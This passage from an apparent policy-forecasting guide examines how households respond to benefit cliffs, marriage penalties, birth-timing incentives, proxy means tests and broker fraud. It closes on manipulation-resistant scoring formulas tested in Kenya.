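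The survey's figure of about a fifth of low-wage workers on benefits does not measure how many bunch below cliffs. A worker who refused one Saturday shift counts the same as one who refused a promotion worth $10,000 a year. Suppose each person who turned down extra hours gave up 5 hours a month. Averaged over all programme participants, the loss would be about half an hour a month each. If each gave up 20 hours, the average would be more than two hours, and the economic loss would be four times as large, but the survey answers would be the same. In *The Impact of Benefits Cliffs and Asset Limits on Low-Wage Workers*, Roll, Despard and DeHorn (2026) set out to estimate the hours and earnings lost. Those estimates would be more useful for forecasting than the percentages in their preliminary results.

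People can also respond to a cliff that doesn't exist. Roll and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people on cash assistance often believed that savings limits were much stricter than they were. Someone who stops saving at $1,000 because she wrongly believes that is the limit answers the survey truthfully, but her savings would not appear in any bunching at the legal limit because she stopped well below it. Tax or benefit records would therefore not show a real harm of the rule, and moving the legal limit might not reduce that harm unless somebody told her about the change.

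The share of people in the survey who said they had acted to keep a benefit did not closely follow the size of its cliff. It was about a quarter for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash assistance programme, 14.2 percent for SNAP, and only 4.8 percent for child-care assistance, which can be worth thousands of dollars. Some of these groups were very small, so the differences may be partly due to chance. People may also find it easier to turn down a shift to keep a benefit whose rules they deal with every month than one whose limit they seldom think about.

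Stated responses can be smaller or larger than measured ones. Roll and colleagues' question covered everyone on a programme, including people with incomes far from a limit, whereas a bunching study counts people close to one. The survey also didn't ask about IRA contributions or about unreported cash, which people might have been reluctant to admit to. But someone who turned down a job for several reasons may name the benefit because the interviewer asked about it. A forecaster can use the survey to learn which kinds of response to look for, then estimate their size from records of pay, savings or hours.

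### Comparing the cases

The responses in the table are in different units, so averaging them would be meaningless. To forecast the effect of a new cliff, an analyst should look for the case with the most similar stakes and ways of adjusting. The British case is the payroll tax notch described earlier, from Adam, Browne and colleagues' *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020).

| Case | Money at stake | Who could respond | Response |
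|---|---|---|---|
| US marketplace, 2014 | From nothing for many younger people to about $9,000 a year for a couple aged 62 | Marketplace buyers near the line, especially those able to use an IRA | Modest bunching and an elasticity of 0.5, partly through deductions |
| US marketplace, 2014–2017 | On average about $100 a month for younger workers and $400 to $600 for older ones | Households without an offer of employer insurance | No clear change in earnings, hours or employment, but a weak test |
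| US marketplace, 2026 | $9,679 a year for a single person of 60 with an average premium | People able to change their income or their prediction of it | Sign-ups just above the line down 44 percent; number who lowered their incomes unknown |
| Austrian disability insurance | Part of the pension | Recipients able to do some work | Large, sharp bunching but a small elasticity |
| Japan's 1.3 million yen limit | At least 210,000 yen a year, plus health insurance | Spouses of employees, mostly women in part-time jobs | About a fifth of married women in part-time jobs say they limit their work because of this or another limit |
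| British payroll tax before 1999 | Up to 9 percent of an employee's earnings, plus the employer's share | Mostly part-time employees with flexible shifts | Fewer than a quarter of those who would clearly gain moved below the limit |
| US low-wage workers, 2023 | Varies by programme | Participants in any of 11 programmes | 21.8 percent report at least one response; amounts not measured |

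## Forecasting marriages, living arrangements and births

Tax and benefit rules often depend on who lives in a household as well as on what it earns, so a wedding, a birth or a move can change a family's income by thousands of dollars. In a survey by Roll and colleagues, some low-wage workers said they had changed their family plans to keep a benefit. A forecaster needs to know how many people do this, and whether they make different decisions about marriage, children and living arrangements or only change the timing or what they report on a form.

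### Computing a marriage penalty

A marriage penalty is the money a couple loses by marrying, and a marriage bonus is the money it gains. An analyst calculates either one by comparing what the two people would pay in taxes and receive in benefits as singles with what they would pay and receive as a married couple. Many benefit rules count everyone in the home, married or not, so the analyst also needs a total for the couple living together unmarried.

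The Congressional Research Service's *Marriage Penalties and Bonuses in the Federal Tax Code* (2026) gives the example of two single parents who each have one child and earn $25,000 in 2026. Suppose each also receives a child-care grant like Dana's, worth $4,000 and available only to households with incomes of $32,000 or less.

| | Living apart | Living together, unmarried | Married |
|---|---|---|---|
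| Income tax before credits | −$170 | −$975 | −$1,780 |
| Child tax credit | $3,570 | $3,985 | $4,400 |
| EITC | $8,499 | $8,499 | $3,348 |
| Child-care grants (invented) | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total received | $19,899 | $11,509 | $5,968 |

Moving in together costs these parents $8,390, nearly all of it in lost grants. Marrying costs them another $5,541, mostly in lost EITC. Each parent's income is barely past the point where the credit starts to shrink when they are single, but as a couple they are $18,840 past it. They also replace two one-child credits with a single two-child credit, which is worth less.

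The small tax increase in the middle column comes from a rule about single parents. Those who pay more than half the cost of their home can file as "head of household", which gives them a larger tax-free allowance. Two people who share a home can't both pay more than half, so one of them has to file as an ordinary single person. An analyst who compared only the first and last columns would attribute a loss of $13,931 to marriage, but a couple already living together could save only $5,541 by staying unmarried.

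Other couples gain by marrying. If a childless worker who earns $15,000 marries a parent of two who has no earnings, their combined tax refund rises by $7,528. The US Treasury estimated that in 2023, 37 percent of married couples who filed jointly paid a penalty, averaging $1,820, and 53 percent received a bonus, averaging $4,911. Those figures leave out couples who didn't marry because of a penalty, so penalties are probably more common among couples in general.

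Legislatures cannot easily stop marriage from changing a couple's taxes. Suppose each partner in one couple earns $50,000, while in another couple one partner earns $100,000 and the other earns nothing. If tax rates rise with income, the second couple pays more in total before marrying. A government that wants both couples to pay the same once married has to change at least one couple's tax when they marry. It can avoid this by taxing everyone individually, but then the two married couples pay different amounts on the same total income.

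### Four outcomes that a count can confuse

If a marriage penalty rises and fewer people file taxes as married couples, some couples may have given up on marrying. Others may have moved a December wedding to January, which saves a year's penalty because US tax law uses a couple's marital status on December 31. Some may have separated or never moved in together. The rest may have married as planned and told the tax office they were single.

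These responses have different consequences. Moving a wedding by a month costs the treasury one year's penalty and changes little else. A couple who live apart pay two rents, and their children may see less of one parent. When a couple misreport their status, the treasury loses money but their home and marriage stay the same.

The number of marriages counted also depends on the data source. *Do Marriage Tax Penalties Cause Delayed Marriage Reporting?* (Gorman and Splinter, 2026) cites an estimate of 62 million American marriages in survey data for 2010, compared with 56 million in tax data. Some couples call themselves married in a survey before they legally are, while others hide a legal marriage from the tax office. Earlier studies that relied on what couples reported could therefore have counted some late reports as late marriages.

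### Weddings and births near a deadline

Sweden replaced its lasting pension for widows with a much smaller benefit, but unmarried couples with a child could still secure the old pension by marrying before the end of 1989. *I take thee as my lawfully wedded husband and my social* (2012), an account of a talk by Petra Persson, an economist who studied the reform, reports that a record number of couples married in the last quarter of 1989.

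A count of weddings in one quarter cannot show how many of the couples would have married later anyway. If the reform only brought weddings forward, the number in later years should fall by the same amount. *Does Marriage Matter for Children?* treats the boom as a source of extra marriages and uses it to study whether children benefit when cohabiting parents marry. Extra marriages are plausible because the couples had only one chance to secure the pension, and a wedding changed little for people who already lived together and had a child.

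Changes in timing are easier to see when people only have to wait. American widows can generally keep Social Security benefits based on a late husband's record if they remarry at 60 or later, but may lose them if they remarry earlier. *Widows Waiting to Wed?* finds that this rule affects when widows remarry, mostly among those very close to 60. The pattern does not appear before 1979 or among divorced women, whom the rule generally does not cover, so the benefit explains it better than turning 60 itself does.

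Births offer an even cleaner test of timing. In May 2004 Australia announced a payment of $3,000 for every child born on or after July 1. Seven weeks' notice was too short for anyone to conceive a child in response, so any change around July 1 had to come from moving births already due. In *Born on the first of July*, Gans and Leigh (2009) found that births fell sharply just before July 1, then rose that day to their highest daily number in thirty years.

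Gans and Leigh estimate that parents moved more than 1,000 births, about a quarter of them by more than a week. They did so mainly by rescheduling induced labor and cesarean sections. Births moved again in July 2006, when the government raised the payment.

American parents have a similar incentive every New Year, since a child born on December 31 brings a full year of tax benefits. In 1999, Dickert-Conlin and Chandra studied a sample of 170 births from the two weeks around New Year and found that raising the benefit by 10 percent, from $401 to $441, increased the chance of a December birth from 51.6 to 53 percent. If that were right, parents would be extremely sensitive to small sums.

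Later work found a much smaller effect. LaLumia, Sallee and Turner (2013), in *New Evidence on Taxes and the Timing of Birth*, used tax returns covering more than 800,000 births from 2001 to 2010. The returns gave exact birth dates and a better measure of each family's tax benefit than the survey answers used in the earlier study. They compared families whose benefits differed because of income, state, year and number of children, and found that an additional $1,000 in tax benefit raised the chance of a December birth by about 1 percentage point. By their calculation, the earlier study attributed the same increase to $33.

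The larger study deserves much more weight, because 170 births are too few to measure a change of one or two percentage points. Its result also fits the national trend, in which the average tax value of a child rose substantially over the years but the share of births in the last week of December did not rise with it. Moreau's *The Zero Effect of Income Tax on the Timing of Birth* found no clear link in French tax data from 2010 to 2016, although a study of a German tax incentive did find a large response.

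The Australian and American results can be roughly compared as shares of a week's births. Australia had about 250,000 births a year, or 4,800 a week, so parents there moved about a fifth of a normal week's births. The American benefit averaged about $1,700, which would move 1.7 percent of the births in a two-week period, or about 3 percent of a week's births. The Australian response was therefore about six times as large, though the payment was less than twice as large in local currency.

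Parents may have responded more in Australia partly because the rule there was simple and in the news. About 5 percent of American parents with a late-December baby did not claim the child on that year's tax return, and gave up $1,700 on average. Doctors also have to agree to an early delivery, and LaLumia and colleagues suggest that the low-income parents with the most to gain were less able to arrange one. In Australia, many parents only had to postpone a procedure that a hospital had already scheduled.

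### Whether couples marry at all

The premium tax credit can create large marriage penalties because the income limit for two people is only about a third higher than the limit for one. Ruth, who gets a credit of $9,938 when she earns $60,000, would lose all of it if she married a man with the same income. For other couples, marriage makes a partner eligible for the credit.

Isaac and Jiang (2022), in *Tax-Based Marriage Incentives in the Affordable Care Act*, used these differences to study marriage. They took couples who lived together, married or not, from a large census survey covering 2012 to 2017, and calculated each couple's incentive as follows:

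marriage bonus = credit if married − the two credits if single + insurance fines avoided by marrying

The fines applied to people without health insurance. People may change how much they work after marrying, which changes their bonus, so simply comparing couples with large and small bonuses would be misleading. Isaac and Jiang therefore predicted each partner's earnings from patterns in the 2012 data and calculated the bonus from those predictions. The remaining differences in bonuses came mainly from changes in the law and from local insurance prices, which couples could not influence.

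A bonus worth another $100 a month raised the chance that a couple was married by 0.29 percentage points, or about three more married couples in every 1,000. As a check, Isaac and Jiang repeated the analysis for couples who had no reason to respond because both partners had insurance through an employer, and found no effect.

In the published version, Isaac and Jiang (2025) also found a larger negative response to the "family glitch". Until 2023, a worker's family could not get the credit if the employer's plan was affordable for the worker alone, even if covering the whole family was not. A person could therefore lose the credit by marrying someone whose job offered insurance. This difference is a reason not to use the 0.29 figure for every insurance rule. The study included only couples who lived together, so it left out people whom a rule had kept from moving in together.

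When a court ruling required the federal government to recognize same-sex marriages, those couples faced marriage penalties and bonuses for the first time. According to the Congressional Research Service, Friedberg and Isaac found that these had small effects on marriage, somewhat larger among low-income couples.

### Cash welfare and the earned income tax credit

There is only weak evidence that American cash welfare has a large effect on marriage, although critics have long argued that it discourages marriage by supporting mothers who raise children alone. In a study that the Congressional Research Service reviews, Isaac found that neither the old welfare programme nor Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which replaced it in the 1990s, affected rates of marriage or divorce.

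According to Gorman and Splinter, an earlier study by Teitler and colleagues estimated that taking part in the newer programme delayed marriage by 12 to 16 months. Both results could be right, because a delay need not stop a mother from marrying. But women who receive cash assistance may be less likely to marry soon for other reasons, such as having a partner without steady work. Researchers who compare women on and off the programme can easily misattribute that difference to the programme.

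The EITC seems to have more effect on divorce than on marriage. Isaac found that a more generous credit increased divorce among lower-earning women but did not change how likely people were to marry. Many studies would not show this because they measure only whether a woman is married in a given year, which combines decisions to marry with decisions to divorce. A forecast of single parenthood that considers only whether the credit deters marriage would leave out mothers who become single parents through divorce. The credit may encourage divorce by penalizing marriage, but the extra income could also make it easier for a woman to leave a bad marriage.

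Most of these studies consider one tax or programme at a time. Ilin, Kotlikoff and Pitts calculated one marriage tax, covering both taxes and benefits, for single people in a census survey. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *A Novel Look at the Marriage Penalty*, they estimate that this tax lowers a low-income 25-year-old mother's chance of being married at 35 by 7.52 percent. If 40 in every 100 such mothers would be married at 35 without the tax, about 37 would be married with it.

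This effect is larger than most of the others, and it is plausible because low-income parents can lose several benefits at once. It is also less certain, because the institute describes the finding as a correlation between penalties and marriage. Mothers who face large penalties may differ from other mothers in ways that also affect whether they marry.

A benefit can affect whether people marry even if it doesn't penalize marriage. Chatterjee found in *Impact of the Affordable Care Act Medicaid Expansions on Marriage and Divorce* that adults with a high school education or less became less likely to marry after their states expanded Medicaid. Some of them may no longer have needed a spouse's insurance. Isaac and Jiang's estimate of the expansions' effect on marriage was also negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

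### Do dates really move more easily than lasting decisions?

Many of these results fit the simple forecasting rule that people will change a date for money but seldom change whether they marry or have children. American research on births seemed to fit it too. One early study found that a $100 increase in the tax value of a dependent led to 2.1 to 4.2 more births per 1,000 women, but LaLumia and colleagues report that a later update found a much smaller effect, and only on the timing of births.

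The Australian baby bonus is the main evidence against the rule. The e61 Institute's *Baby Bonus led to more children, not just earlier births* (2025) estimates that the payment raised births by 6.5 percent, or about 16,250 babies in its first year. That is about sixteen times the number of births that Gans and Leigh found parents had delayed until after the start date. Mothers exposed to the policy also had 6.8 percent more children by 2022, so theextra births were not just children they would have had later anyway.

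Births rose by 10 percent among mothers with no taxable income and hardly at all among higher-income families, which fits a response to money. Timing also helps separate additional births from births whose dates were moved. Akyol and Vergili (2026) point out in *Future of Bonus Babies* that babies conceived after the announcement could not arrive until about February 2005, so births moved from June to July 2004 could not be part of that later rise.

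*The contribution of increases in family benefits to Australia's early 21st-century fertility* used a survey that followed people over several years and found that the bonus had only a slight effect after accounting for the economy, working conditions and other influences. This differs substantially from the e61 estimate of 6.5 percent, which would account for about half of the rise in Australia's fertility rate from 1.73 to 1.96 children per woman between 2001 and 2008. The survey may have included too few births to detect an effect of that size, but the e61 estimate could include some of the effect of other family benefits that became more generous in the same period.

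Even if e61 is right, each additional baby cost the government about $50,000, because it paid the bonus for every birth, including the great majority that would have happened anyway.

Sweden is a second exception, if many of its couples would otherwise never have married. American births are an exception in the other direction, since parents rarely changed even the date of a birth. A better forecast starts with how much a family would have to change to get the money. A Swedish couple with a child only had to marry to secure a valuable pension. An American couple due in January needed a doctor's cooperation and a good understanding of tax law to have the baby in December, for a much smaller gain. A couple who would have to live apart to keep a benefit face a far larger change than either.

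### Marriages that couples do not report

Gorman and Splinter studied couples who marry but do not tell the tax office. They used both spouses' names to match Minnesota marriage records to federal tax returns from 2001 to 2022. Of about 208,600 newlywed couples, 2.3 percent filed as unmarried for the year of their wedding, although the law required them to file as married.

| Couple's position if it files as married | Share filing as unmarried |
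|---|---|
| Marriage bonus | 1.5% |
| Penalty of about $4,000 | 4.3% |
| Penalty of about $6,500 | 8.2% |
| Penalty of $7,000 to $9,500 | 14% |

Couples with a bonus lose money by filing as unmarried, so most of the 1.5 percent probably made a mistake. The rise above that level suggests that some couples misreport on purpose. The later behavior of misreporting couples supports this. They faced an average penalty of $377 in the last year before they reported their marriage and had an average bonus of $374 in the year they reported it.

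Confusion still leads some couples to misreport. Those who married in November or December had about four times the odds of misreporting, whatever their penalty, perhaps because they did not realize that a wedding late in the year counts for the whole year. Even among couples with the largest penalties, about 86 percent reported their marriage on time.

The true rates are probably higher. The linked data include only couples who eventually filed as married, so the study leaves out those who never did. Newlyweds nationally also resemble Minnesota's misreporters more than its honest filers. For example, they have lower incomes and more children.

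Parents barely shifted the timing of births around New Year, but self-employed parents adjusted the income they reported to raise their EITC, much as Garin and colleagues found. LaLumia and colleagues estimate that these adjustments cost the government around $750 million a year, and think they are most likely evasion.

### Why living together is hard to verify

A marriage has a date and a certificate, so an agency with access to the records can check it easily. The United States has no national marriage register, and the IRS finds most false claims about marital status only through audits. Gorman and Splinter suggest that if the IRS had up-to-date records of marriages and divorces, it could reject an incorrect return when a couple files it online. Many countries already fill in parts of people's tax returns from population registers.

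No certificate shows that a couple lives together, and each programme defines living together in its own way. SNAP generally treats people as one household if they live together and usually buy and prepare food together, but spouses who share a home count as one household even if they buy and prepare food separately. SSI can treat an unmarried couple as married if they live together and present themselves to others as married. British officials deciding whether two people are a couple consider whether they share a home and money, how stable the relationship is, whether they care for children together and how they appear to others.

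US tax law also has to define living apart. A married parent may be able to file as head of household if the spouse did not live in the home during the last six months of the year and the parent paid more than half the cost of the home, according to Loyola University New Orleans' *10.2.4 Filing status cannot be "married filing separately*. To check the claim, an auditor has to establish where the spouse was living months earlier and who paid the bills.

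Agencies usually start by checking the address on a claim against a lease, driver's license, school record or another person's benefit claim. They can then interview the claimant or visit the home. But an address shows only where someone is registered. Isaac and Jiang used survey data partly because tax records cannot distinguish a cohabiting couple from roommates.

Suppose a matching program finds 1,000 parents who claim benefits as single but share an address with another adult, and 400 of them are living with a partner. If the agency stopped payment in every case, it would wrongly cut off 600 families with a lodger, a roommate or a former partner who never updated his address. It would also miss couples who live together but have different addresses on record. Caseworkers can reduce both errors by asking about bank accounts, meals and sleeping arrangements, but those questions are intrusive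 and the answers are hard to prove.

Some cases have no clear answer even when everybody tells the truth. If Dana's boyfriend spends four nights a week at her home, buys some of the groceries and pays rent elsewhere, two caseworkers could disagree about whether he lives with her. A legislature could avoid the problem by counting only legal spouses, but then a couple could keep a benefit by living together without marrying. The Institute for Family Studies (2025) warns that the opposite approach, a separate tax status for unmarried couples, would be complicated and might seem too intrusive.

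A forecast for a rule based on living together needs an assumption about enforcement. If an agency begins checking addresses and the number of declared couples rises by 5 percent, some couples may have stopped hiding a partner, and caseworkers may have reclassified others against their will. The agency's records would show the same increase if more people had moved in together. A confidential survey that asks who slept in the home the night before could help researchers tell these explanations apart.

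## Anticipating manipulation of the facts a rule measures

Some eligibility rules depend on one fact, such as whether a claimant lives with her boyfriend. Many poorer countries need dozens of facts about every household, because most people there farm or work informally and have no income records to check. Households can change or misreport these facts, and so can the officials and brokers who fill in the forms.

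### A score made from possessions

A proxy means test estimates how poor a household is from things an interviewer can see or ask about. The government first uses a detailed survey to work out how well each possession or feature of a home predicts what a household earns or spends. Interviewers then go door to door recording only those items, and a formula turns them into an estimate. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes a census of this kind that covered 25 million households in Indonesia in 2015.

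In a hypothetical example, Sari is a mother of two whose government uses a formula to estimate each household's monthly spending per person. The formula starts at $40, and households with an estimate below $80 receive a benefit.

| Fact about Sari's household | Effect on the estimate | Cheapest way to change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Brick walls | +$20 | Rebuild the house |
| Flat-screen television | +$15 | Put it under a cloth |
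| Motorbike | +$25 | Leave it with a neighbor |
| Two children | −$5 each | Borrow a nephew for the visit |

Her estimate is $90, so she gets nothing. If she hides the television, it falls to $75 and she qualifies. If she passed off a nephew as a member of her household, it would fall only to $85. The walls affect the estimate more than the television does, but people wouldn't tear down their walls to get a benefit, so the walls are the safer fact to use.

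A forecaster can go through a real questionnaire in the same way, asking how far each fact moves the score and how hard it is to change or hide. Manipulation also depends on who stands to gain. A family with an estimate of $70 already qualifies, and one at $150 would fail even if it hid both the television and the motorbike. The forecaster should therefore watch families a little above the line, along with anyone who is paid or elected for getting them under it.

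Real households rarely know the weights. Banerjee and colleagues report that governments let people see the questions but almost always keep the formula secret.

### Colombia's formula reaches the town halls

In Colombia, officials learned the formula, but the public did not. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2010), Camacho and Conover studied the records of about 18 million urban residents whom interviewers scored between 1994 and 2003. Scores ran from 0 for the poorest to 100, and an urban family needed a score of 47 or less to get subsidized health insurance. The national government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring program, and municipalities did the interviews and processed the answers.

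At first, many Colombians thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around the mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials a presentation and a pamphlet that explained the formula. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than at or just below it, and the gap grew over time. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no such gap, so Colombia's 1999 recession can't explain it.

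Some of the records suggest that town hall officials falsified answers, though families could also have lied to the interviewers. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk handled all the interviews. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent scored below the eligibility line, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey.

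Politics seems to have mattered too. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close. At other times the closeness of the race made no difference. Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had altered scores, about a third of the number who should have qualified.

This is strong evidence of what officials may do when they know the formula and control the records, but much weaker evidence of what households would do if they knew the formula, since the government never set out to tell them. Colombia began a second census in 2003 with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating that census too.

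### What Indonesians owned and what they said they owned

Indonesia kept its formula secret, which let Banerjee and colleagues test how households respond when they know only the questions. They worked with the government to add two questions to the 2015 census, each with two versions. For the first, interviewers in some provinces, chosen at random, asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and those elsewhere asked how many rooms it had. The second was about either active SIM cards or a modern toilet. The final formula used none of the four answers, but households could not have known that.

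About six months later, households across the country answered questions about all four items in a separate national survey that has no role in awarding benefits. Even so, people in the provinces with the television question were 16 percent less likely to report owning a television.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that at least 94 percent of the drop was in what people reported, not in whether they bought televisions. Television sales would have had to fall by 62 percent to produce that difference in six months, and retailers' figures showed no fall. A year later, the difference in reports had disappeared.

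Answers about rooms, toilets and SIM cards did not change. Banerjee and colleagues suggest why, though they admit they are speculating. They rebuilt the formula to include the new items and found that many television owners would have raised their chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points by denying that they had a television, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. Rooms and toilets are also hard to hide from an interviewer who walks through the house. SIM cards are easy to hide, but the average household had two, so people may not have seen them as a sign of wealth.

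The experiment is good evidence that adding one question to a long list, with unknown weights, does not change what people buy. It doesn't show what would happen under a published formula, where Sari would know that her television alone disqualified her from the benefit. People boarded up their windows when England and Scotland taxed houses by the number of windows, a rule anyone could understand.

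The false reports were also harmful because Indonesia uses the national survey to calculate its poverty rates. By prompting people to give false answers in that survey, a question in the benefits census could make the country look poorer than it was.

### Cows, children and identity numbers

The country of Georgia also scores households, but there the households themselves manipulate the scores. Its cash benefit falls in steps as the score rises, with an especially large drop at 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can ask for a new assessment after a year. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* that first scores were distributed smoothly around 65,000, but final scores bunched just below it. The share of households asking for a new assessment jumped from about 10 percent just below the line to 30 percent just above it. Reassessments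 started by the agency showed no such jump.

Households that had asked for a second interview were much less likely to have livestock when it took place, though their land and houses had not changed. The records don't show whether they had sold the animals or moved them to a cousin's field. The difference matters more for livestock than for a television, because a family that sells its cow loses milk and income.

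McConnell and Millán-Quijano estimate the cost of manipulation at 25 percent of the original spending on the households they studied. They treat a request for a new assessment as a sign of manipulation, but some of the first scores must have been wrong, and a household just above the line has the most reason to have a mistake corrected. The households that responded to the line were also somewhat poorer than others near it. Part of the 25 percent may therefore have gone to people the programme was meant to help.

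An outside record can stop some false reports almost at once. American taxpayers could once claim a dependent child by writing down a name. For tax year 1987 the government began requiring a Social Security number for each dependent aged five or over, and several million dependents disappeared from tax returns. Some may have been real children whose parents had not yet applied for a number, but many had never been valid claims. LaLumia and Sallee found in *The Value of Honesty* (2013) that far more people had passed up the chance to invent a dependent than had taken it, although it would have saved them a substantial amount of tax. A forecaster who assumes that everyone who could gain by lying will lie would greatly overestimate the response.

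### Brokers who enroll people without asking

Someone other than the claimant sometimes gains from a false answer. Insurers on the American health insurance marketplaces pay brokers for the customers they enroll. The premium tax credit can cover the whole premium, so a broker can enroll someone who never sees a bill and may not know about the policy.

In November 2025 a federal jury convicted the president of a brokerage and the head of a marketing company over a scheme of this kind. According to the Justice Department's *President of Insurance Brokerage Firm and CEO of Marketing Company Convicted*, they submitted fraudulent enrollments in fully subsidized plans to collect millions of dollars in commissions. Becker's Payer Issues' *2 sentenced in $233M ACA subsidy fraud scheme* reports that the government paid out at least $180 million and that each man received a 20-year sentence. Some of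 the applications were for people whose incomes were too low to qualify for the credit.

That minimum income is the notch where self-employed people bunch on their tax returns. An application for someone who earns less than the minimum has to state a higher income to qualify. A researcher who counted applications might therefore see a pile-up above the line and conclude that poor households knew the rule well, even though some of them would not know that an application had been filed in their name.

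The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (2026) that at least 160,000 applications for 2024 had changes the customer had probably not authorized. Complaints tied to confirmed cases more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. In the first half of 2024, CMS, which runs the federal marketplace, received 134,368 complaints from people who said someone had enrolled them without their consent. That summer, CMS suspended 200 agents and brokers in under three weeks (CMS 2024).

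GAO found that CMS was good at checking brokers' licenses but poor at checking customers' consent. Some broker accounts had submitted more than 800 enrollments in a day, a sign that several people were sharing a login. In 2024 CMS began to make brokers log in again every 12 hours instead of every 30 days, and the number of sessions fell sharply. GAO also examined three state marketplaces with stronger controls, such as a one-time passcode to confirm the customer's consent, and recommended that CMS consider similar controls.

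A passcode shows only that someone agreed, so it would not catch a customer and broker who invent an income together, or a customer who doesn't exist. GAO tested the federal marketplace with fictitious applicants, and the marketplace approved all four submitted for 2024. Of 20 submitted for 2025, 18 still had coverage that September, according to Roll Call's *ACA marketplace allowed fake enrollees, possible fraud, GAO says* (2025). GAO warns that the test was too small to show how common fraud is among real enrollees.

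If the broker lied about her income, the customer may have to repay the credit, and she can lose access to her doctor if her plan changes. Penalties aimed at claimants will do little to deter intermediaries, so forecasts for a rule that intermediaries help to apply need a separate estimate of what those intermediaries earn from each approval.

### Designing a score for people who will react

Besides using outside records and passcodes to protect particular facts, a designer can choose the weights in the score to account for manipulation. Computer scientists call this strategic classification. The designer sets a rule, people who know it adjust their behavior, and the designer judges the rule by the decisions it produces after they adjust. Developers normally fit a score to data from people who had no reason to pretend, so its accuracy on those data can be a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

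Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a method for doing this and tried it in Kenya, where lenders use people's phone habits to decide who gets a small loan. In their model, each person has a natural level of every habit, such as the number of calls he would make in a week if nobody were scoring him. Moving away from that level costs him money or trouble, and each further step costs more than the last. He stops when another step would cost as much as it would add to his payment:

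change in a habit = (weight in the score ÷ cost of changing the habit) × the person's ease of gaming

An ordinary formula for identifying high earners added 0.625 cents to a person's payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. The researchers estimated the cost of changing behavior at 0.591 cents per action squared for calls and 0.035 for texts. For someone with an ease of gaming of 1, the model predicts about one extra call a week (0.625 ÷ 0.591) and 11 fewer texts (0.395 ÷ 0.035).

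An ordinary regression chooses weights that minimize the average squared gap between the right answer and the score. Björkegren and colleagues minimize a different gap:

right answer − score after people have changed their habits

This leads to lower weights on habits that are easy to change. Halving a weight halves how much people change the habit, and each unit of change adds half as much to the score, so the total gain from manipulation falls to a quarter. A modest cut in the weight can therefore remove most of the distortion while keeping some of the information. The new formula in Kenya lowered the weight on calls slightly, from 0.625 to 0.542 cents, but cut the weight on texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents.

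Gaming can make decisions less accurate because some people find it easier than others. If everyone found it equally easy, all the scores would shift by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. People would waste effort, but the decisions would be just as accurate. Kenyans at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their habits about 2.5 times as easily as those at the 10th, so under an ordinary formula, part of a person's score reflects how good they are at gaming it. Manipulation can even improve decisions if the people who find it easiest are the ones a programme wants to reach.

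The model fits phone habits better than Sari's television. It assumes that the burden of gaming rises smoothly, which implies that everyone games a little whenever a habit has any weight. But a household either hides its television or does not, and most American taxpayers never claimed a child who didn't exist. For facts like these, the designer would need to know what share of people would lie, as well as how much of a burden lying would be for them.

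### The Kenyan experiment

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks participants had no task, so the app recorded their usual habits. In other weeks they were offered money to change a single habit, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. Their responses showed how hard each habit was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones.

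In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use looked like that of a certain type of person, such as a high earner. Participants were randomly assigned either the ordinary formula or the new one. Some were told only what the app was meant to predict, while others saw the exact weights and had a calculator that showed how each change would affect their payment. The table gives the root mean squared error in the payments, a measure of typical error that counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones. The average payment was about $3.

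| What the app was guessing | Formula | Secret | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Ordinary | $3.24 | $3.87 |
| Income | Designed for manipulation | $3.23 | $3.66 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity combined | Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
| Income, intelligence and phone activity combined | Designed for manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Publishing the ordinary formula raised its combined error by 23 percent. When published, the new formula had an error 13 percent lower than the published ordinary formula and only 8 percent higher than the secret ordinary formula. Björkegren and colleagues present that 8 percent as an upper limit on the accuracy lost to transparency. But the new formula was also more accurate than the ordinary one when both were secret, so an agency already using it in secret would see its error rise by 13 percent on publication, from $3.80 to $4.31.

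These results support the method, but they are weak evidence of how a poverty score would perform. The income comparison used fewer than 100 person-weeks in each group. Phone habits explained only about 2 percent of the differences in income between people, so the formula had little accuracy to lose, and a better score might lose more. Participants also had only a week to react and a few dollars to gain, while a household may have years to learn how to keep a benefit worth hundreds.

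An agency could use the idea without running such an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research staff and American online workers, to predict how far Kenyans would change each habit for money. Their guesses implied that the costs of changing habits were lower than the experiment measured, but the implied and measured costs had a correlation of 0.75. Caseworkers who have watched families answer a questionnaire for years could probably rank its items by how easy they are to manipulate at least as well.

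### Should the rule be secret?

Developers often keep a scoring formula secret and refit it periodically as people adapt. Secrecy helped in Kenya, where every formula made larger errors once participants could see it. Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners often guessed wrong about what the formula rewarded. They tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, when the formula rewarded the opposite, although these estimates were noisy.

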